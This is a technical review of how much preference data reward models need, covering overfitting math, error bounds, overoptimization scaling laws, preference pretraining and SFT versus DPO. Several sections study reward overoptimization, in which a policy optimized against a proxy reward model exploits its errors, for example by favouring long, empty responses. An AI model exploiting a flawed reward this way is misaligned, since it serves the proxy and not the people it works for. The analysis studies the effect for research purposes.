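$$y\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,y+\beta\,\sigma\bigl(r(y_A)-r(y_B)\bigr)$$

With $\beta=0.7$, a label of 1 becomes 0.72 when the model predicts a probability of 0.6. If the data contain many comparisons of a pair, its scores reach sensible values before the labels have moved far. With only one comparison, the label drifts towards one half before the scores have moved much, and the pair stops affecting training.

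Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They built reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters by replacing the last layer of fine-tuned language models with a new linear layer. A separate 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the ground truth and generated the labels. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while the smoothed version's test loss kept falling until it converged. Policies trained on the ordinary reward models became overoptimized within a few thousand steps, while those trained on the smoothed ones kept improving.

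The remedy probably would not help a group with 20 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues used a large validation set to choose the best version of the model after each pass, and a small group has no such set. Their method also distinguishes well-covered pairs from rare ones, but in a small group's data every pair may be rare. If each response had its own score, smoothing would pull all the gaps between scores towards zero, which would prevent confident mistakes but would not teach the model what the group likes.

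### How well a perfect fit predicts new pairs

Even when the scores stay finite, the head's weight vector can point in the wrong direction. We can estimate the likely error by assuming better data than any group could supply. In this idealized case, the group's true scores come from a weight vector $w^*$, and each training comparison reveals the exact gap $w^*\cdot z_i$ instead of only its sign. We also assume that the difference vectors $z_i$ are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction, as vectors with independent standard Gaussian entries do.

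With $n$ smaller than $d$, infinitely many weight vectors reproduce all the gaps. Soudry and colleagues note that gradient descent on squared error, started from zero, finds the shortest one. This minimum-norm fit is the projection of $w^*$ onto the space spanned by the training vectors. The data determine only this part of $w^*$.

The training vectors span a random $n$-dimensional subspace. On average, such a subspace contains a fraction $n/d$ of the squared length of any fixed vector, as Zhilin Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains in a monograph on deep learning theory. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the fitted and true weight vectors, then

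$$c^2\approx\frac{n}{d}$$

The angle determines the accuracy on new pairs. In the plane that contains both weight vectors, each has a perpendicular line that separates "prefer A" from "prefer B". The two vectors disagree about a new pair only if it falls in the wedges between these lines, which take up a fraction $\arccos(c)/\pi$ of the plane. Hence

$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{\arccos(c)}{\pi}$$

With $n=20$ examples and $d=4{,}096$, $c$ is 0.07 and the accuracy is 52%. Sixty examples raise the accuracy to 54%. Reaching 70% requires $c^2=0.35$, which takes about $0.35d$, or 1,400, examples. Reaching 90% takes about 3,700.

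Accuracy is near chance because two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular. A new difference vector is therefore almost perpendicular to each of the 20 in the training data, which gives the head almost no basis for a prediction. Accuracy falls slightly further, to about 51.8%, when the head is trained on choices alone instead of exact gaps. With so few examples, that fit is close to the sum of the difference vectors, each multiplied by its label. If the choices are also as noisy as in the $\gamma=2$ example, accuracy is 51.3%.

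The fitted head matches the training pairs perfectly but gives nearly equal scores to the options of a new question, because its weight vector is only about 7% as long as the true one. A reward model that has memorized its examples in this way would therefore assign nearly uniform probabilities to those options.

### Effective dimension

Language models' embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, because the models have learned from enormous amounts of text that some differences between sentences matter more than others. If the embeddings were isotropic, varying equally in every direction, learning a preference from a few dozen examples would be hopeless. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, remark that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on a low-dimensional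 manifold, a thin curved sheet within the full space, but they don't measure this.

Effective dimension is the number of directions that carry most of the variation. One common measure uses the variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ along the embedding's principal directions:

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

If all 4,096 variances are equal, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 4,096. If 20 directions have variance 1 and the other 4,076 have variance 0.001, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is about 29. A group's preferences are then far easier to learn if they depend on those 20 directions. Treating $d_{\text{eff}}$ as $d$ gives a rough idea of the gain. With 20 exact examples, accuracy is 65% in 100 dimensions and 85% in 25.

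The head can still memorize labels when the effective dimension is low. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable when points are not in general position, but the 4,076 minor directions here still have a variance of 0.001, so a head with large enough weights can use them to fit random labels. Gradient descent learns the high-variance directions first, and stopping early or penalizing large weights reduces the head's use of the others.

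The gain also depends on the group's preferences lying along the high-variance directions. Suppose a group differs from everyone else mainly in its distrust of companies, and the embeddings barely vary along the direction that corresponds to this distrust. The head would learn from a few dozen examples what most people like, but not what distinguishes the group.

Some evidence from robotics suggests that small adjustments to a pretrained reward model need little data. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a simulated robot that could already close a drawer to close it from the right-hand side. When they fine-tuned the robot's whole existing reward model on 200 simulated preferences, it gave high scores only to a narrow range of movements, and the robot might push the table instead of closing the drawer. A low-rank correction to the frozen reward model kept the original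 skill and, across several tasks, often needed fewer than 100 preferences. These reward models were small networks that scored physical movements, so the numbers don't carry over to text.

### Noise and shortcuts

Noise in the labels does the most damage at intermediate dimensions. Zhilin Zhao's monograph gives the expected squared error of the minimum-norm fit when the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and the true weight vector has length $\rho$. For isotropic features and large $n$ and $d$, it is

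$$\rho^2\left(1-\frac{n}{d}\right)+\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n}\quad (n<d),\qquad\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d}\quad (n>d)$$

The first term is the part of the preference that the examples don't capture. The terms with $\sigma^2$ come from fitting the noise. They become very large when $n$ is close to $d$, because the head then has just enough parameters to match every label and often needs huge weights to do so.

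The table applies these formulas to 20 examples, with a noise variance half as large as the variance of the true gaps. A head that gave every response the same score would have an error of 1. The last column is only approximate because its formula is meant for samples much larger than 20.

| Dimensions | Accuracy on new pairs, no noise | Squared error with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 52% | 1.00 |
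| 100 | 65% | 0.93 |
| 25 | 85% | 2.20 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.50 |

In 4,096 dimensions, the noise hardly matters because the head has learned almost nothing. In 25 dimensions, the noisy fit is more than twice as bad as no fit, even though the same head would do well with clean labels. A penalty on large weights would remove much of this error. So a per-group reward model can fail by learning too little or by fitting noise in the few directions that matter. Both could be called overfitting, but only the second makes predictions worse than a uniform guess.

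A reward model fitted to a small sample can also learn features that match the group's choices only by chance. Suppose a feature, such as how many numbers a response contains, has nothing to do with the group's preferences. In 20 comparisons, the chance that the preferred response has more of it at least 15 times is 2%. With 100 such features that vary independently, the chance that at least one matches the choices this well is 88%. With 200 comparisons, the chance that a particular feature matches at least 75% of the choices by luck is less than one in a billion.

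More data of the same kind doesn't remove a systematic shortcut. If a group likes thorough answers, and thorough answers in the training data are usually longer, the head may learn to reward length. It would then give a high score to a long but empty response, however many such comparisons it was trained on. Marta and colleagues cite earlier research in which irrelevant features misled reward models even with thousands of comparisons. To separate length from thoroughness, the training data needs pairs in which the shorter response is more thorough.

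### What a general error bound adds

The calculations above assume isotropic features. In the 2023 paper, Zhu and colleagues proved a bound that holds for any fixed features, provided that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with a linear score. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted weights $\hat w$ satisfy

$$\lVert\hat w-w^*\rVert_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\kappa^2\,n}+\lambda B^2}$$

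- $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$ summarizes how much the training comparisons vary in each direction. The norm on the left is $\lVert v\rVert_M=\sqrt{v^\top Mv}$, so an error counts heavily in directions that the data cover well and lightly in the others.
- $d/n$ is the number of dimensions per comparison. Once this term dominates, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.
- $\log(1/\delta)$ is the price of greater certainty. Moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises it only from 3.0 to 6.9, which is negligible beside a $d$ of 4,096.
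- $\kappa=1/(2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB})$ is the slope of the logistic function at $LB$, where $L$ is the greatest length of an embedding and $B$ the greatest allowed length of the weights. When the scores can be far apart, the choices are nearly certain and say little about the exact size of the gap, so $\kappa$ is small and the bound is loose.
- $\lambda$ is any positive number. It makes the left-hand side count errors in directions the data don't cover, and $\lambda B^2$ is the price for doing so.
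- $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the data and has no stated value.

The limit $B$ rules out infinite scores from the start. Without the $\delta$ and $\lambda$ terms, the right-hand side is about $73C$ when $LB=1$ and there are 20 comparisons and 4,096 dimensions. The left-hand side can never exceed 4, so the bound guarantees nothing unless $C$ is small.

More comparisons would lower the right-hand side, but the norm on the left limits which errors the bound covers. With 20 comparisons, $\Sigma$ has variation in at most 20 directions. In the other directions, at least 4,076 of them, an error of any size adds nothing to the left-hand side unless $\lambda$ is positive. The bound therefore covers new pairs that resemble the training pairs, but not pairs that differ from them in other ways, such as pairs about guns when the reward model was trained on questions about privacy.

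Zhu and colleagues also show that a small error in this norm doesn't guarantee good choices. In their example with four possible responses, always choosing the highest-scoring one loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons there are. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each estimate before choosing makes the loss shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The margin protects against choosing unfamiliar responses whose scores are high by accident.

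### The head start of supervised fine-tuning

SFT also adjusts millions of weights to fit the same few questions, so everything above seems to apply to it too. The most important difference may be that SFT starts with a language model that already assigns probabilities to the answers to a survey question. A reward model starts with a new scoring head whose weights are zero or random, so its initial scores carry no information about anyone's preferences.

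The linear model shows how much this could matter. If gradient descent on squared error starts from weights $w_0$ instead of zero, it ends at the exact fit nearest to $w_0$:

$$\hat w=w_0+P\,(w^*-w_0)$$

Here $P$ is the projection onto the space that the training vectors span. The examples correct the starting weights within that space, and elsewhere the starting weights remain as they were. For isotropic features, the squared error left over is on average

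$$\left(1-\frac{n}{d}\right)\lVert w^*-w_0\rVert^2$$

Suppose $w_0$ has a cosine of 0.6 with the group's true weights. It then ranks 70% of pairs correctly before seeing any examples from the group. A head starting from zero in 4,096 dimensions would need about 1,470 exact gaps to do as well. SFT on a language model isn't linear regression, so these figures only illustrate the size of the possible advantage. The reward model also benefits from pretraining through its embeddings, but it has to learn from the group's examples which direction in the embedding space means "preferred".

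If this explanation is right, a reward model trained on very few questions should give every answer roughly the same probability. An SFT model should stay close to the base model's default answers while correcting errors the base model makes on every question. One such error is putting too much probability on a single answer, and 15 questions may be enough to fix it. SFT's advantage should be largest for groups whose opinions the base model already predicts well, and it should shrink as the number of training questions grows.

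The 2023 experiment complicates this explanation because Llama2's default answers scored below a uniform guess. With that model, SFT started from a worse position than a head that gives every option the same score. To do well, SFT had to correct this starting point quickly. The default answers may have ranked the options usefully but with far too much confidence, in which case a simple correction would have been enough. We can't tell from Zhao and colleagues' alignment score, because it doesn't separate ranking from confidence.

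A good starting point is also not enough on its own, because how far training can move the weights matters too. Marta and colleagues' fully fine-tuned reward model and their low-rank version started from the same pretrained weights, but only the fully fine-tuned model lost its original skill.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of the starting point. In the 2023 comparison, SFT and the reward model had different starting points, but they also differed in their loss functions and in how they produced shares. Marta and colleagues compared several ways of updating a pretrained reward model, but they didn't test SFT or a reward model trained from scratch.

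A direct test would be to train two reward models on the same questions with the same loss. One would have a new scoring head, and the other would start with the language model's log-probability for each answer as its score and learn a correction to it. The softmax would turn the second model's initial scores back into the base model's answer shares, so the loss and the labels would both have to use log-shares to keep the scale consistent. If the second model matched SFT and the first did not, the starting point would be the cause. If both did worse than SFT by a similar margin, the cause would have to be the loss or the training settings.

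## How many preference examples does a reliable reward model need?

The number depends mostly on what the model has learned about preferences before training starts. A plain language model with a new scoring head may need thousands of comparisons before its scores predict preferences better than chance. An existing reward model that only has to learn how one user differs from other people can improve somewhat with about ten.

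The number of examples needed also depends on how the reward model is used. Picking the better of two responses requires only a modest advantage over chance, but picking the best of ten thousand is riskier because the highest-scoring response is often one that the model overrates.

### Starting from a plain language model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how reward models improve with data. They needed more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They labeled the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels. The proxies were GPT-3 models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters and new scoring heads. Of the 100,000 comparisons, 10,000 were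 held out as a test set.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size had a loss close to that of random guessing, and using them to select responses barely improved the gold score. Above 2,000, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. However, the larger ones didn't need many fewer comparisons to pass the threshold. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding about size may be a quirk of their set-up, since it contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal results.

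Proxies trained on small datasets also take fewer training steps, but their scores were limited by a lack of information rather than training time. When Gao and colleagues made four passes through the same data instead of one, the gold score didn't change. One pass through four times as much data did substantially better. More passes might not have helped the reward model in the 2023 survey experiment either, although nobody has run the same check with 60 survey labels.

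The threshold is close to the 1,400 exact examples that a scoring head on 4,096 unstructured dimensions needs to reach 70% accuracy. That may be a coincidence, because the smallest proxies had far fewer dimensions but roughly the same threshold.

The figure of 2,000 assumes a perfectly consistent rater, because the labels came from a gold model. Human raters who waver or disagree would make more examples necessary. Better language models should reduce the number, because their embeddings already separate good responses from bad ones more clearly than those of small GPT-3 models did.

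### Overoptimization

Gao and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when someone optimizes harder and harder against a proxy. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-n selection this is

$$\text{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

so choosing the best of 16 responses uses 1.8 units and choosing the best of 1,000 uses 5.9. With $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold score's gain over the starting policy closely followed

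$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. A larger $\alpha$ makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger $\beta$ makes the proxy's errors start lowering it sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

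The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the whole gain is lost at four times the optimal KL, and beyond that the responses are worse than they were at the start. With reinforcement learning, the whole gain is lost at about 7.4 times the optimal KL.

Random errors in the scores can't explain the decline. Suppose a proxy's score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for noise, and the share of the apparent gain that is real is

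$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise has nine times the variance of the true reward, only a tenth of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward, but the true reward still rises. It falls only if the proxy is wrong about responses unlike those in its training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy that has learned to reward length and then scores answers much longer than those it was trained on.

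More training data raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but $\alpha$ and $\beta$ didn't follow a simple pattern as the amount of data changed. A developer with 500 comparisons therefore can't use the formulas to decide when to stop.

### A ceiling on what the comparisons can buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took up that question with a deliberately simple model. Imagine a huge stock of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$. A new prompt makes each response a suitable answer with a fixed probability. The policy must choose one of the suitable responses, and all it has to go on is a set of comparisons that someone made beforehand, without knowing the rewards or the prompt. A base policy that ignores the comparisons earns $\mu$ on average. The gain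 $\Delta$ is how much more an informed policy earns, and it can't exceed

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards.
- $M$ is the number of comparisons.
- $p$ is the probability that a given response suits a given prompt. It stands for how well comparisons made for some prompts carry over to others.
- $K$ is the KL budget, meaning the furthest that the informed policy may move from the base policy on average.
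- $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, and each has its own short proof.

For the KL budget, the proof uses the fact that the average of any function $f$ under a distribution $P$ is at most $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)+\log\mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$. Let $P$ describe what happens under the informed policy and $Q$ what happens under the base policy. Let $f$ be $t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen response and $t$ is any positive number. The base policy chooses without regard to reward, so its last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

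$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

and the best choice of $t$, which is $\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, turns the right-hand side into $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. A response that appears in no comparison has an expected reward of $\mu$, so choosing it adds nothing to the gain. On average, no more than $2pM$ of the compared responses suit the new prompt, and the policy can't do better than to pick the best of them. The best of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. Replacing $N$ with $1+2pM$ gives the limit, where the extra 1 covers the option of choosing an average response.

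This ceiling applies however the developer fits the reward model, and to noisy labels as well as clean ones. The table gives the ceiling for $p=0.01$, assuming the KL budget is large enough not to matter. The last column converts the ceiling into a number of candidates for best-of-n selection, using Gao and colleagues' formula for KL.

| Comparisons | Compared responses that suit a new prompt, on average | Largest possible gain | Best-of-n size at which the data become the limit |
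|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.8σ | 2 or 3 |
| 200 | 4 | 1.8σ | 12 or 13 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 2.7σ | about 110 |
| 20,000 | 400 | 3.5σ | about 1,090 |

A gain of 0.8σ, which corresponds to a response better than 79% of the alternatives, is a very generous upper bound for 20 comparisons. Suppose the 20 comparisons cover 40 different responses. The winner of a comparison is on average 0.56σ above the mean, but the chance that at least one of the 20 winners suits a new prompt is only 18%. A policy that picks a suitable winner whenever there is one would gain about 0.1σ.

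Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can get within a constant factor of the ceiling. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair once, which reveals the whole ranking of those responses. The guarantee only applies when $p\sqrt{2M}$ is at least 4. With $p=0.01$, that requires at least 80,000 comparisons, which is too many for the guarantee to be useful to a small group.

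The ceiling depends on $M$ and $p$ only through their product. Twenty comparisons that carry over to every prompt ($p=1$) have the same ceiling as 2,000 that carry over to one prompt in a hundred, so doubling $p$ halves the number of comparisons needed to reach a given ceiling. This model assumes that comparing two responses gives no information about a third, but a real reward model learns about similar responses through its embeddings, which $p$ represents only crudely. The model also assumes that the comparisons are the only source of information about the rewards, so a reward model that has already learned from other people's preferences can exceed the ceiling.

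### How hard to optimize against a small-sample model

Once $K$ reaches $\log(1+2pM)$, further optimization can't raise the upper bound on the gain. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a KL budget that grows with $\log(pM)$. For best-of-n selection, this means the number of candidates should be roughly proportional to the number of comparisons. A reward model trained on 20 comparisons should be used to choose among a handful of responses, not hundreds.

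Further optimization can do harm or merely waste effort, depending on how the reward model scores unfamiliar responses. In the theory, the ideal proxy scores each response at its expected reward given the data, so a response unlike anything in the data gets an average score. Optimizing against this proxy never lowers the true reward on average. A scoring head fitted to a few examples gives unfamiliar responses largely arbitrary scores, and a long enough search will find one that scores high by chance.

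The value of $p$ for a real group is unknown, so the candidate numbers in the table are only illustrations. They also don't carry over to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, so a KL budget that suits one method would be wrong for the other.

### Testing the predicted growth

Aouad and colleagues tested their prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model as the rater and proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from LMArena's public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 responses to each and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They trained each proxy for one pass over training sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ selection reached at any $n$ on 128 new prompts with 8,192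 responses each.

For ten proxies of the smallest size, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for one based on $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and only the larger proxies gave statistical grounds for preferring $\sqrt{\log M}$ to $\log M$. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels, and when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n selection with an idealized form of reinforcement learning.

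Growth this slow means returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

It also means that the first comparisons should be the most valuable, which conflicts with the 2022 finding that the first 2,000 have almost no effect. Three of the ten small proxies had about 2,000 comparisons or fewer, and the fit is too close to leave much room for a flat stretch at the start. The newer proxies were Qwen3 models from 2025, which presumably started with much better embeddings than the GPT-3 models. But the two experiments also differed in their prompts, responses and gold models, so the cause of the discrepancy is uncertain.

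These results support the shape of the curve but not the values in the table above, because Aouad and colleagues fitted the constant and the slope to the data and didn't estimate $p$. They also used the gold scores to find the best $n$ for each proxy. A real group has no gold scores, so it would probably stop too early or too late. All 600 comparisons in their smallest training set came from two prompts, and the same number spread over 600 prompts might have produced a better proxy.

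### Starting from other people's preferences

In both experiments the proxies started with no training on preferences. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had already tried to give reward models a better start by adding a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary language-model training and fine-tuning. The model learned from millions of pairs that needed no extra labeling: more and less popular answers on Stack Exchange, comments on Reddit, and Wikipedia passages before and after someone reverted vandalism.

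They then fine-tuned the models on several smaller datasets covering summaries, common-sense sentence completion and ethical judgments. With 500 pairs, the extra stage significantly helped models above about 1 billion parameters but had no effect on smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less.

Before fine-tuning, Askell and colleagues trained models on forum preferences. If a forum preferred answer A to answer B, they could train the model to score A above B, but it worked better to pair each answer with a copy of itself under the opposite label and train the model to score "good: A" above "bad: A" and "bad: B" above "good: B". After fine-tuning, models that had started this way were on average 5 percentage points more accurate with 500 pairs, and 2 points more accurate with 5,000, than models that had started with the ranking. Askell and colleagues suspect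 that a model which has learned one ranking has to unlearn it when the next dataset ranks things differently. A group whose preferences differ from the forum's would face the same problem.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea on a much larger scale, training models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, labelled by users' votes. They then fine-tuned each model on three datasets of different sizes, with and without this first stage. The table gives the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on two tests. In one, the model must pick which of two responses a Chatbot Arena user preferred, and in the other, which of two pieces of code is correct.

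| Fine-tuning comparisons | Chatbot Arena users, without forum stage | With forum stage | Correct code, without forum stage | With forum stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 64.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% | 69.3% |
| 100,000 | 65.1% | 66.9% | 67.3% | 70.2% |
| 800,000 | 68.1% | 68.9% | 72.2% | 73.5% |

With the forum stage, reward models trained on 7,000 comparisons did better on both tests than those trained on 100,000 without it. The fine-tuning datasets also differ in content and quality, so the difference of 93,000 isn't an exact measure of how many comparisons the forum stage saves. The saving is still large, but it shrinks as the fine-tuning data grow.

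The forum stage helped much more with finding correct code than with predicting what people like. Wang and colleagues saw the same difference during the forum stage. As they added forum data, the larger models kept getting better at spotting errors and finding correct answers, but on tests of subjective preference the loss soon stopped falling or even rose. They suggest that people want different things from a response, and that forum users' preferences conflict with those of the test's raters, especially about length. Forum data may therefore teach the model what a correct answer looks like, but a group still has to supply examples of its own preferences.

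They also found that early in training, the reward model got 82% of pairs right when people had preferred the longer response, but only 57% when people had preferred the shorter one. The first figure hardly changed afterwards, while the second rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. A reward model trained on only a small sample may stay at this early stage and score responses mostly by length.

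### Synthetic examples

Another approach is to manufacture extra examples from the ones a group has supplied. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, did this without generating any text. Their method, LENS, works on the embeddings that a frozen Llama model with 8 billion parameters produces for each response:

1. A small network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each embedding into a short code of 16 numbers and to reconstruct the embedding from it. Its training also pushes the codes of preferred and rejected responses somewhat apart.
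2. The method adds a little random noise to each code and reconstructs an embedding from the result. This gives a new point close to the original response.
3. The new point inherits the original's label. Pairing new and old preferred points with new and old rejected ones produces a larger training set for the scoring head.

The labels are correct only if a small change doesn't make a good response bad. Tao and colleagues prove that this holds when the noise and the reconstruction error are small compared with the original gap in quality.

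The experiment started with 1,000 comparisons from a public dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. The resulting reward model picked the best of 16 responses, and a separate reward model graded its choices. The average grade was 1.43 without synthetic examples, 1.94 when they made the training set four times as large, and 2.20 when they made it eight times as large. Adding noise directly to the embeddings gave at most 1.46, so the gain depends on having learned which changes are realistic. With only 100 original comparisons, quadrupling the training set with synthetic examples raised the average grade from 0.68 to 0.93.

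The synthetic examples contain no new human judgments. They probably help by discouraging the scoring head from relying on tiny accidental differences between embeddings, much as a penalty on large weights would. If that is right, they can reduce overfitting to noise but can't show what a group thinks about subjects its examples don't cover. With 100 real comparisons, adding synthetic examples produced about a third of the improvement that came from having 1,000 real comparisons, if both tests used the same dataset. Tao and colleagues didn't test smaller samples, and their grades come from a reward model instead of people.

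### Unlabelled responses

Responses are much easier to obtain than judgments, so a group could also supplement its few comparisons with a large pool of unrated responses. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward model itself to label such a pool separately for each user, then trains on the labels in which the model is most confident.

Comparisons alone don't allow this. Suppose a reward model gives the two responses to one prompt scores of 101 and 100, and the two responses to another prompt scores of 1 and 0. Both pairs are in the right order, but the rejected response to the first prompt scores far above the preferred response to the second. No single cut-off can then separate good responses from bad ones. PerSPL fixes this by adding a penalty that pulls the average score of each pair towards zero:

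$$L_{\text{centre}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{r^{+}+r^{-}}{2}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected response. In the example, both pairs would move to 0.5 and −0.5. The method then uses the user's labelled pairs to estimate the probability that a response with a given score is one the user prefers. It labels the responses for which this probability is very high or very low, ignores the rest, retrains the model and repeats.

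The system starts with two large advantages. Its embeddings come from Skywork V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on preference data. It also learns between two and five scoring directions from other users' comparisons, so it only has to find the right mixture of them for a new user. The table compares its accuracy for new users with that of Skywork V2, which has no information about those users.

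| Dataset | Users | Comparisons from each new user | Skywork V2 alone | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 9 | 82.4% | 95.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | Simulated from human ratings | 10 | 67.4% | 71.2% |
| Reddit summaries | Real | 50 | 64.6% | 70.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real | 12 | 76.9% | 81.0% |

Very little of this improvement came from the unlabelled responses. Xu and colleagues ran the same system without them on HelpSteer2 and the Reddit summaries. Including them raised accuracy by 0 to 0.6 percentage points for new users, and by 0.5 to 1.8 points for users whose comparisons had helped to train the shared directions. Without the centring penalty, the unlabelled responses lowered accuracy for this second group by 2.9 to 6.5 points.

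More comparisons from a new user didn't help much either. On a version of HelpSteer2 with more varied simulated users, going from 10 comparisons to 50 raised accuracy from 65.5% to 66.0%. A few comparisons are enough to find a good mixture because there are at most five directions to mix. The remaining errors come from what the shared directions and the embeddings leave out, which a new user's comparisons can't correct.

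The real-user results come from only 20 new users for the Reddit summaries and 19 for Chatbot Arena, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little.

### The numbers side by side

The table below collects results for each starting point. Accuracies from different tests aren't comparable, because some choices are much easier to predict than others. For example, Skywork V2 alone gets 82% on one dataset and 65% on another. "Simulated" means that a reward model or a formula supplied the preferences. In the rows for Tao and colleagues, people labelled the training data, but a reward model graded the results.

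None of these experiments produced a good reward model by training a plain language model on a few dozen comparisons. The experiments that succeeded with 9 to 50 comparisons all started from a trained reward model and directions learned from other users.

| Starting point | Examples used | Result | Raters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 model, new scoring head | Under about 2,000 | Near chance | Simulated | Gao and colleagues |
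| Qwen3 model, new scoring head | 600 to 300,000 | Peak gain grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$ | Simulated | Aouad and colleagues |
| Frozen Llama model, new scoring head | 100 | Grade of 0.68 | Human labels, simulated grader | Tao and colleagues |
| The same, with synthetic examples | 100 | Grade of 0.93 | Human labels, simulated grader | Tao and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters | 7,000 | 64.8% | Real | Wang and colleagues |
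| The same, after 15 million forum pairs | 7,000 | 66.7% | Real | Wang and colleagues |
| Skywork V2, nothing known about the user | 0 | 64.6% (Reddit), 76.9% (Chatbot Arena) | Real | Xu and colleagues |
| Skywork V2 embeddings and shared directions | 9 or 10 | 95.5% (PersonalLLM), 71.2% (HelpSteer2) | Simulated | Xu and colleagues |
| Skywork V2 embeddings and shared directions | 50 or 12 | 70.1% (Reddit), 81.0% (Chatbot Arena) | Real | Xu and colleagues |

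## When does direct supervised fitting do better, and when does it do worse?

Direct supervised fitting is most likely to beat a reward model when the group can supply answers, only a few answers are possible, and the scores have no use beyond predicting those answers. The 2023 survey experiment met all three conditions. A reward model is more useful for judging long, newly written responses, but the evidence for that comes from samples far larger than 20.

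Few experiments compare SFT with an explicit reward model, meaning one with its own scoring head, on a handful of examples. Zhao and colleagues ran one in 2023. Suh and colleagues later showed that SFT on answer shares can make good use of thousands of survey questions, but they did not show how a reward model would have done with the same questions. Most other experiments compare SFT with DPO, or DPO with an explicit reward model. We can't combine those results to tell whether SFT or an explicit reward model does better, because even if both beat DPO, either could still beat the other.

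### SFT against DPO on a fixed budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) asked how a developer with a fixed annotation budget should divide it between good answers for SFT and comparisons for preference training. They tested four tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering helpfully, following precise instructions and solving grade-school maths problems. Their main models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, and they repeated the tests on versions with 1 to 3 billion. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and the share used for SFT ranged from none to all. When they used both methods, they ran SFT before DPO. They did more than 1,000 training runs in total.

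With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using all of them for SFT worked best. With more examples, it was better to use more of them for comparisons. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

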